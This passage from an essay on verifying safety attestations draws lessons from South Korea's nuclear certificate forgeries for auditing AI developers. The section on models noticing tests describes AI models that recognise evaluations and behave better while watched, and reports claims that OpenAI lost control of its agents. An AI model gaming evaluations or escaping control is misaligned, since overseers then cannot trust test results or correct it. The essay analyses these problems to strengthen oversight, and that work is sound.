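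According to KINS, the review covered about 290,000 domestic documents, of which 2,234 (about one in 130) were false and 1,583 could not be verified. Among equipment qualification reports, where a forgery is more dangerous, 62 of 2,699 were false. That is one in 44, about three times the overall rate.

The 62 false reports were also unevenly spread. Kim's figures show that 33 of 501 environmental reports (6.6%), which cover conditions such as heat and radiation, were false, compared with 29 of 2,198 seismic reports (1.3%), which cover earthquakes. The simulated reactor accident that JS Cable's product failed is an environmental test. Few laboratories can run it, which may have made cheating more tempting and safer, but we can't tell from these figures why the rates differ.

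The review took years. If each of the 290,000 documents needed only 15 minutes, the checking alone would take one person about 40 working years. The regulator finished assessing the follow-up on domestic documents in September 2015 but was still reviewing foreign ones in November 2018. KINS counted 3,264 issuing bodies in 60 countries, and some had presumably closed, merged or thrown away old files.

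### Why the published counts differ

Several totals for the false documents have appeared over the years, and they look inconsistent.

| Count | Documents reviewed | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, October 2013 | about 240,000 | 2,287 | not given |
| Kim, citing 2014 figures | 294,935 | 2,225 | 60,832 |
| NSSC, 2015 | 289,983 | 2,134 | not given |
| KINS, later | about 290,000 | 2,234 | 1,583 |

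The first two rows are almost certainly the same count. Kim lists the 62 false qualification reports separately, and adding them to his 2,225 gives the government's total of 2,287. The figures also match for each group of reactors. World Nuclear News reported the government's count as 277 forgeries at 20 reactors and 2,010 at eight newer units. Kim has 247 ordinary documents and 30 qualification reports for the first group, and 1,978 and 32 for the second.

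The government may have reported fewer reviewed documents because it left out those that nobody had yet been able to check. Excluding unverified documents lowers Kim's total to about 234,000, close to the government's 240,000.

Reviewers later reduced the number of unverified documents from 60,832 to 1,583, while the number of false ones hardly changed. (The 3,408 that Green mentions probably belong to a stage in between.) Some documents may have joined the false count and others left it, but most of the unverified ones seem to have been genuine and merely hard to trace, so "unverified" shouldn't be taken to mean "probably forged".

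The last two totals of false documents, 2,134 and 2,234, differ by exactly 100, so one of them may contain a wrong digit. Cho and Shim report the regulator's total as 2,134, or 0.7% of the documents, and that percentage fits 2,134 better than 2,234. Reviewers may just as easily have found more forgeries after 2015. Either way, the share of false documents is below 1%.

A more important disagreement concerns foreign qualification reports. KINS found no false ones, and Cho and Shim write that a complete review of qualification reports in 2017 turned up no fabrication, yet state auditors had reported some false foreign reports. Most likely, KINS and the auditors used different tests of falsity. A reviewer who compares a copy with the issuer's original will call the report false only if they differ, while an auditor who asks whether the test was done properly may call it false even if they match.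 If so, the finding of no false reports means only that the copies matched the originals. Alternatively, some of the auditors' suspicions may have turned out to be mistaken once the issuers replied.

### What a 10% sample can find

Most buyers can't afford to check everything, so they check a sample. Suppose inspectors had picked a tenth of the 2,699 qualification reports at random and could always recognise a false one. Each of the 62 false reports would have had a 90% chance of escaping. The chance that all of them escaped is

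0.9⁶² ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15%. The inspectors would almost certainly have discovered that Korea had a problem. But they would have found only about six of the false reports, and they would have missed any particular one, such as a report on safety cable, nine times out of ten.

A sample is much less likely to raise the alarm when false reports are rare:

| False reports in the files | Chance that a 10% sample finds at least one |
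|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 62 | 99.85% |

Inspectors can find more false reports if they treat the first one as a lead and check everything its tester ever signed. Suppose the 62 false reports had come from ten testers, with about six each. A 10% sample would have a 47% chance of catching any given tester, so inspectors who followed up this way could expect to find about 29 of the false reports instead of six. The NSSC did something similar with foreign-made parts. An early sample of 2,075 contained eight cases of fake documents, and the NSSC then planned to check far more.

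Inspectors could also put more effort where a false report would do the most harm. Checking all 501 environmental reports would have taken less than twice as much work as checking a 10% sample of all qualification reports, and it would have found all 33 false ones. Inspectors could have chosen these reports because they covered accident conditions, under which a bad part could be disastrous, without knowing in advance that they were more often false.

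These calculations assume that a check always exposes a false report. If a check exposes only half of the false reports it is used on, the chance that a 10% sample finds none rises to about 4%. Phone calls to testers that had joined in the fraud would expose none.

### Reports that go straight to the buyer

Before the scandal, a testing body gave its report to the supplier, which passed it on to KHNP. A later rule has testers send their reports straight to the buyer. This change is cheap and sensible because the supplier no longer handles the document and so can't alter a result or reuse an old certificate. If it invents one, KHNP will notice that nothing has arrived from the testing body named on it.

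Speakers at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's workshop suggested electronic ways to do the same job. A certificate could have a QR code that links to the issuer's own record, or testers could store results on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are very hard to change. But the ledger would also preserve any false result that a tester entered.

Requiring Saehan to send its report directly to KHNP would not have stopped the control cable fraud, because KHNP would have received the same false report sooner. The Canadian laboratory would have had to send its results directly to KHNP, or to someone else if KHNP wanted the failures hidden.

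Catching an assessor that takes part in the fraud requires checking the work itself. Électricité de France, which runs the French reactors, told the workshop that it makes unannounced visits to suppliers' factories and orders confirmatory tests from its own staff or outside laboratories. Participants also advised regulators to work from original documents and other evidence that a part is authentic.

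Sometimes examining the part alone is enough to reveal a fake. Kim describes counterfeit capacitors at Millstone, an American nuclear plant, that were discovered through a check of their dimensions. American regulators had warned in 1989 that a label in an odd place, or a tag attached with screws instead of rivets, could indicate a fake. A worker can check for these signs in minutes, though doing so wouldn't have caught the cable.

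South Korea now inspects its testing bodies every year. Cho and Shim report that inspectors found 262 rule breaches between 2016 and 2019, and that about 55% of them concerned quality assurance, such as tests that didn't follow the body's own registered programme. Another 21% concerned equipment, often its calibration. None of this amounts to fraud, but a badly calibrated oven can still produce a false pass. Inspectors who ask for calibration records every year are also more likely to notice if a test never took place.

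Repeating a test independently can still be difficult. By August 2020 Korea had only two bodies accredited to run the simulated reactor accident test and one accredited to run flame tests. A buyer who doubted a flame test would have had to send the sample abroad or back to the laboratory that first tested it.

The KINS representative said in 2018 that the effectiveness of the Korean reforms was hard to evaluate. If reviewers find fewer forgeries, suppliers may have become more honest, or forgers may have become more careful. One way to tell would be to slip some known false documents into the files and count how many the reviewers catch.

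### The same checks on an AI evaluation

A reader of an AI evaluation first needs to know whether the assessor tested the model that people use. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, appeared near the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version for download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and the released version later ranked far lower.

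Something similar happened with two of JS Cable's samples, which passed the accident test only after the testers skipped the dose of radiation that imitates years in a reactor. Both sets of results were real, but they didn't describe the product in use, because the samples were the right cable but hadn't been aged, and the Llama entry was a different version of the model. The Korean case was far more serious, since the companies hid the truth about a part needed in an emergency, while Meta had disclosed the difference and a leaderboard is not a safety certificate. But a reader who looked only at the result could have missed the problem in either case.

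A developer could let assessors confirm a model's identity with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the assessor computes the hash of the model it tests, a later auditor can check whether the developer released the same file. An assessor that can only send questions to the developer's servers can't do this, because it never sees the file. The hash doesn't cover the instructions and safeguards that the developer adds around the model, and a change to those can matter as much as a change to the model.

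The test settings can change a result just as much. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If an attacker can try ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An assessor who reports 20% is correct, but a reader worried about a patient attacker needs the 89% figure. The tools the model could use and the time it had to reason can also change the result.

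The logs need to be complete as well as accurate. In the cable case, an accurate log of the one sample that passed a valid test would have been very misleading without the logs of the other eleven. AI assessors and developers can easily run a test many times and keep only the most favorable run. One safeguard is to number the runs before they start and include the hash of each log in the next one, so that removing a bad run later leaves a visible gap.

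The assessor can then sign the logs digitally, using a key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would have helped in Korea, where the altered results still went out under the Canadian laboratory's name. Saehan could not have changed a digitally signed file without invalidating the signature, although KHNP or the regulator would have had to ask for the signed file. But a signature can't prove that the signer told the truth, and the Canadian laboratory could have signed a false result if it had joined the fraud.

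The best check on the numbers is a back-check like those used on Gujarat's pollution auditors. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model and give a second team access to it. The two results will still rarely agree exactly, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an assessor reports a 30% success rate on 200 tasks, and a second team tests the model on 200 fresh tasks of the same kind. Chance alone could easily put the two results up to nine percentage points apart. The back-check would probably expose an assessor who had understated the result by 15 points, but not one who had understated it by five.

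Larger samples shrink the nine-point margin slowly. To halve it, each team would need 800 tasks. If the second team reruns the original tasks, more of the remaining difference will come from the assessor and less from the choice of tasks, but the team will also repeat any mistakes in them. So it makes sense to rerun some of the original tasks and write some new ones.

Finally, readers should ask who decides what gets published. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence this, along with the other terms of an assessment. According to NPR, some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, much as a testing lab might send its report straight to the buyer. Neither practice stops the evaluator or lab from slanting its own findings.

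Publishing a full report isn't always wise, because a report on how a model could help someone make a weapon may contain details that should stay secret. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication without giving it undue influence over the conclusions. Both proposals make sense, but the full report should also go to someone outside the company who can tell whether the public version is fair.

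An agreement made before the test can also help. If the evaluator announces in advance that it will publish its findings on a certain date, whatever they are, readers can treat a missing report as a warning. They wouldn't notice missing results from a test they hadn't heard about.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, even though one looked much harder than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

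| Level | What the auditor does | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
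| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company on any matter of substance | Not yet feasible |

Even if the reviewers had been honest, the design company's review of the cable report would hardly have qualified for the lowest level, because they relied on a document that the maker and its chosen tester supplied. An auditor working at something like AAL-2 might have asked for the Canadian laboratory's files and interviewed the engineers, and would have had a fair chance of finding the fraud. But the companies could still have withheld files or coached the engineers, which an auditor could rule out only at AAL-4.

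Since nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, every favourable audit of a frontier AI developer today depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. A careful reader will add "if the company told the auditor the truth" to the conclusion. The lower levels are still useful, because most errors are not frauds and an AAL-1 audit can find a weak safeguard the company didn't know about. Lying is also harder at AAL-2, because a false statement has to agree with emails, computer records and what other employees remember.

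The scale could mislead if developers used it as a mark of quality. "AAL-2" indicates how thoroughly the auditor looked, but a company can do badly in an AAL-2 audit, and a better company might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

The date of an audit matters too. Accreditation for a Korean testing body lasts three years, which is reasonable for a laboratory whose ovens and test chambers change slowly. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For instance, an audit might be valid only while a certain safeguard stays switched on. Someone would then need to monitor the safeguard, preferably not the company alone. For things that change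 more slowly, such as governance, Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments, plus extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

### When a model notices the test

Unlike a control cable being tested for a reactor accident, an AI model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and change its behaviour accordingly. In an open statement reported by NPR in 2026, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they think no one is watching. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra and its successor suggest the same.

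The closest industrial precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, so an assessor might find no guilty employee or incriminating email.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 5% of tasks. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of test tasks, and an assessor who runs 200 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Running more tasks would make misbehaviour more likely to show up, unless the model recognised every test.

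Back-checks with similar tests wouldn't solve this problem. Signed logs wouldn't either, because they would accurately record a model that was behaving better than usual. The AI Assurance Levels deal mainly with deception by the company, but here the company may be as deceived as the auditor.

Still, the evidence doesn't suggest that evaluations are worthless. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now pretty strong evidence that current AIs don't game tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. If he is right, models that cheat are mostly trying to get a better result on the task at hand, which is bad but less worrying than a model that hides its aims for months. This kind of evidence is limited because some of it presumably comes from models that might have known researchers were watching. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, nevertheless considers evaluation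 results among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models.

Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by building them from real tasks with ordinary messy files and leaving out neat moral dilemmas, which rarely come up at work. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests and in normal use. Researchers caught Volkswagen's cheating this way, by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. For AI models, the developer could give assessors a sample of records from ordinary use, with private details removed. If a model ignored its instructions in 2% of real tasks but only 0.1% of similar test tasks, the assessors would have good reason to distrust the test.

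This needs the access to non-public information that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, and it works best for behaviour that is fairly common. A model might handle a million everyday requests before a real opportunity to do something disastrous arose. In such cases, an artificial test may be the assessor's only evidence, and a good result will be convincing only if there is reason to think the model did not detect that it was being tested.

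## How false attestations come to light, and what follows

Both waves of the Korean scandal came to light through tips. Suppliers had been forging certificates for about ten years when KHNP received the first tip in September 2012, and neither KHNP's checks on delivery nor the regulator's inspections had stopped them. The cable fraud had also gone unnoticed for years before an anonymous tip in April 2013.

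After the second tip, the authorities knew which of some 290,000 documents to doubt, and the investigation moved fast. They began in late April, and about four weeks later they had obtained the Canadian laboratory's original report and confirmed the forgery, as Kim wrote in The Korea Times.

The review that followed the tips also deserves credit. It found more than 2,000 false documents, and tipsters had probably named few of them. Other frauds may have been missed by both tipsters and reviewers, and these don't appear in any count.

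### Why more conspirators mean more risk

A fraud that involves several companies can defeat every check on paper, but more people know about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in any given year. If n people know for t years, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ

If each person involved in a forgery independently has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that someone reports it within eight years is 15% for a supplier acting alone and 86% for twelve people at four companies. If fear of dismissal halves each person's annual chance of reporting to 1%, the figure for the twelve falls to 62%.

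The formula is too optimistic in treating the twelve as independent. People who took part in a fraud share the profits and the guilt, and may keep each other quiet. The most likely tipster is probably someone who knows about the fraud but gained nothing from it, such as a junior engineer who saw the original results.

Encouraging such people to come forward raises the chance that a false pass is exposed (p in the inequality) without anyone having to repeat a test.

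### Who exposes fraud in large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines who brought 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to light between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the financial regulator, the SEC, 7%. Journalists exposed more cases than the SEC, although finding accounting fraud was not their main job.

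The Korean cases fit this pattern fairly well. The testers and reviewers, whose job was closest to an auditor's, exposed neither fraud. The nuclear regulator found the false cable report only after someone tipped off the authorities. The tipsters' identities aren't public, so they may have been employees, rival suppliers or someone else.

Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In 82% of the American cases with a named employee, that employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An engineer who expects to lose several years' pay has a good reason to keep quiet, even if he is sure of his facts.

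Financial rewards can change that. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money the government recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. The two groups of companies differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and his colleagues found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

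South Korea tried something similar after the cable case. The NSSC set up a nuclear safety ombudsman who takes reports of wrongdoing from people in the industry, and introduced rewards for useful reports. The ombudsman also lets tipsters report outside the KEPCO group. The tipster of September 2012 had gone to KHNP, which soon acknowledged that some of its employees might be colluding with the forgers. KHNP passed the matter on to the ministry within six weeks, but a tipster who reached a colluding employee might have achieved nothing.

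### The manager who told his own company

Kim Min-kyu, the former sales manager at Hyosung Heavy Industries who described the rigged bids for KHNP contracts, told MIT Technology Review that he reported the corruption through the company's internal whistleblowing system in 2015 because he feared an accident like Fukushima. Hyosung fired him, and he says nothing else came of the report.

He then went to the competition regulator, which referred the case to prosecutors, and in 2018 he took his story to the press. A few months later, prosecutors used his tips to charge six employees of Hyosung and another supplier, LS Industrial Systems, with collusion.

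The charges make his account of the rigged bids more credible, but he is the only source for why Hyosung dismissed him. Still, it isn't surprising that the internal channel failed, since he was reporting a secret agreement that had won Hyosung a contract. An internal channel can work when a few employees cheat their employer, but it is much less likely to work when the employer profits from the cheating.

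### What the offenders paid

The courts sentenced 68 people, among them KHNP's former president, Kim Jong-shin, who had bribed a close aide of the country's president. Penalties for companies are harder to assess because the actual penalty could differ greatly from the announced one.

The government had promised to raise the ban on suppliers that falsified documents from one year to ten, but KHNP reportedly imposed a ban of only six months. This may be because KHNP needed parts and because it can be hard to apply a new penalty to an old offence.

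The length of the ban matters a lot for deterrence. Suppose a supplier makes $200,000 a year in profit from KHNP, and forging a certificate instead of paying for the tests saves it $20,000. A six-month ban would cost it $100,000 and a ten-year ban $2 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of the forgery is $5,000 under the short ban and $100,000 under the long one. The supplier would therefore forge under the short ban and pay for the tests under the long one, provided it believed that KHNP would really enforce all ten years, which it had some reason to doubt after 2013.

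The 2014 act caps the surcharge for hiring a barred retiree at three times the profit from the offence or 500 million won, whichever is higher. The surcharge is therefore weakest, relative to the gain, for the largest deals. If the offender faces no other consequences, breaking the rule for a large deal still pays whenever the chance of the surcharge is below one in three. For a profit of 50 million won, the maximum surcharge is ten times the profit, which is enough to deter if the chance is above one in ten.

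No fine on a supplier could have covered the damage. Green cites a 2014 parliamentary audit that put the loss from the idle reactors at 10 trillion won ($8.4 billion), about 1,800 times the value of JS Cable's 5.5 billion won sale. The cable didn't cause all of the loss, but the gap shows why a safety regulator can't rely on making offenders pay afterwards.

### Why it is hard to ban an assessor you need

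A buyer that bans a supplier or an assessor also harms itself. If the NSSC had suspended South Korea's only accredited flame-test laboratory in 2020 for falsifying a result, every other product that needed a flame test would have had to go abroad or wait. The laboratory would have known this and might have expected a mild penalty.

In 2013 the NSSC did refuse to let the affected reactors run until KHNP had replaced the cable, about four months' work, even though the government expected severe power shortages in August and was considering rolling blackouts, according to World Nuclear News. However, the NSSC was keeping unsafe cable out of use, which is easier to defend during a power shortage than a long ban meant to deter others.

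The case of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shows what can happen when authorities prosecute a major auditor. Andersen was one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron as an investigation approached, and in 2002 prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstructing justice. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen that June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron's accounts.

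In 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff. Destroying an assessor is a drastic penalty partly because nobody can reverse it if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and each became harder to punish. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted it had helped clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed to postpone and eventually drop a criminal charge in return for $456 million and supervision by an outside monitor. Many observers believed the prosecutors wanted to avoid a market with only three firms.

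That settlement may have been too lenient, but it suggests how to handle an assessor that the market can't do without. A regulator can prosecute the people responsible and let the firm continue under supervision. For a laboratory or an AI evaluator, the regulator could require back-checks on a much larger share of reports for a few years, at the assessor's expense. It could also suspend the assessor only from the kind of test it falsified, if someone else can do that test.

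AI evaluators are much smaller than Andersen was. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, called the field "not robust enough right now". If METR made a serious error, a developer or a regulator might keep using it because no one else had the same experience.

### Counterfeit bearings in 2025

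In 2025, a decade after the Korean penalties, abnormal equipment temperatures exposed 718 counterfeit bearings across four of the country's five nuclear sites. The Asia Business Daily reported that they made up a quarter of the plants' bearings in the highest safety grade, which implies about 2,900 bearings in that grade. Finding so many fakes suggests that the penalties may not have deterred suppliers.

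KHNP had raised bearings to this grade itself, so it evidently knew they mattered. But according to the newspaper, inspectors checked little beyond dimensions and materials, and the fakes passed. Such checks caught the counterfeit capacitors at Millstone, but a competent counterfeiter can match a real part's measurements. It is harder to make a fake bearing that passes a test under load. Cho Incheol, the lawmaker who obtained the figures, asked for performance tests and a full investigation of other parts. The newspaper's report includes no answer from KHNP.

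This is evidence that KHNP's checks on delivery were still weak, but it is weaker evidence that the penalties failed. All 718 bearings could have come from one dishonest supplier, and the report doesn't give their delivery dates, so some may be old.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. None of the three is known to have claimed that anyone falsified an evaluation, so their case differs from that of the Hyosung manager. Their case is still relevant because outside evaluators depend heavily on what people inside the company are willing to tell them.

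Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". METR declined to comment.

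The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the background. In early September a news site published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It suspected the three researchers of giving secrets about its models' designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face review. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

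The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Wang said that in her case OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

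Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI does have designs that a competitor would want to see, and any company would worry about disappearing messages to an outsider during a leak inquiry.

The effect on other employees may not depend on whether Korbak or OpenAI is right. If people at OpenAI don't know which conversation Korbak lost his job over, their safest choice is to talk to evaluators as little as possible. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but fear would be a natural reaction.

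Clear rules would help nervous employees share information with outside evaluators at little risk. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI's safety bodies for the company to set out how employees may work with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic had meanwhile made an agreement with METR that directs its employees to share information with the evaluators, except in categories such as model designs.

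### Whom an evaluator inside OpenAI may talk to

In November OpenAI announced the terms for its four new assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as a pilot. Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

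This rule would make it much harder to give a tip. If investigators in Korea had needed to tell the design company before speaking to one of its engineers about the cable, an engineer who wanted to report the altered results would probably not have come forward.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a problem that they would not raise in an interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also gets to approve each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but Apollo itself announced that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo's team can speak to.

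OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they can use a procedure to get OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Zvi reports that the three dismissed researchers see the terms as a retreat from a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators access similar to employees'.

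OpenAI has a fair reason to control who hears about its designs, but it could protect them without learning the name of everyone who approaches an assessor. For example, any employee could raise a safety concern in confidence with an assessor who was still barred from passing on trade secrets, and this wouldn't harm a company with nothing to hide.

### Exposure by the victim

With AI, the first warning can also come from someone the system has harmed. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards. The case concerns OpenAI's own assurances, not an outside assessor's report. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had claimed to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but by its own account it learned that it had lost control of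 its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these claims yet. If the figure is right, most of those incidents probably did too little damage outside the company for any victim to report them. The public would then have to learn about them from OpenAI, its employees or an investigator with the power to demand records.

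## Rules for AI auditors, set against the Korean failures

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California followed in September with two laws about auditors. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and California's auditor registry opens in 2029, so there are no results to judge yet. But the laws' texts show who would choose an auditor, who would pay it and who might notice if it lied.

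### What each rule requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the company sets its own danger thresholds, whereas JS Cable had to meet its buyer's specification. An honest auditor might therefore have to pass an AI company that follows a weak framework.

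The audit also doesn't test the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be, because AI companies now "have all the bargaining power". The Illinois act only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess its risks, and lets the developer decide how much testing they do.

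The first California law, SB 813, creates a kind of official approval for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire an approved one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

The second law covers more auditors but requires less of them. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition probably excludes tests of a model's abilities that no state law requires, so much of METR's and SecureBio's work might not require registration. A draft of SB 813 described in a California Assembly analysis would also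 have counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final version dropped this.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. NPR reports that the EU only recommends outside evaluators. Both can be right, because the code is voluntary and applies only to companies that sign it.

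The White House accord of September 2026 is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

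Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The table compares these arrangements, apart from the EU code.

| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who accredits it | Who repeats its work | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may, at market rates | A state agency | Nobody | The law doesn't require publication of audits |
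| California AB 1405 | The company | The company may | Nobody; the registry is not an endorsement | Nobody, though the agency may investigate complaints | The report goes to the company, which need not publish it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer may | Nobody | Nobody | The developer must publish a redacted report |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody | Nobody | Reports go to a board committee |
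| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Anthropic pays Faculty; METR takes no fee | Nobody | Nobody | Depends on the agreement |

Whatever else these rules achieve, the developer would still pick its assessor under all of them, and nobody would routinely repeat the assessor's work.

California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators and whether it should define an adequate audit.

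### Would these rules have stopped the Korean frauds?

Document forgery is the easiest of the Korean failures to deal with. AB 1405 makes an auditor keep its reports for ten years, so a suspicious copy could be checked against the original, as most of the Korean forgeries could be. Illinois leaves an opening for forgery because the auditor gives its report to the developer, which then sends a redacted copy to the state, much as Korean suppliers passed on their own test reports to KHNP. Having the auditor also send a copy directly to the state would fix this at almost no cost.

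A large developer is unlikely to forge an audit report, but it may be tempted to redact too much. Illinois allows redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, and the developer has to explain them. Even the attorney general is entitled to see only the redacted version. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

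Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a far smaller share.

Result falsification, the offence in the cable case, is harder to prevent. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a pass, but an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will get it hired again. If it makes $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for another four years only if the report is favourable, an unfavourable report would lose it $800,000, even if this year's fee is fixed. Saehan may have been in much the same position.

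The rules on personal ties would not have covered Saehan's reported ties either, because those were to its reviewer. AB 1405 bars an auditor from auditing a company only if the auditor has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence from that company.

AB 1405 also restricts moves between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company, worked on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version has no waiting period.

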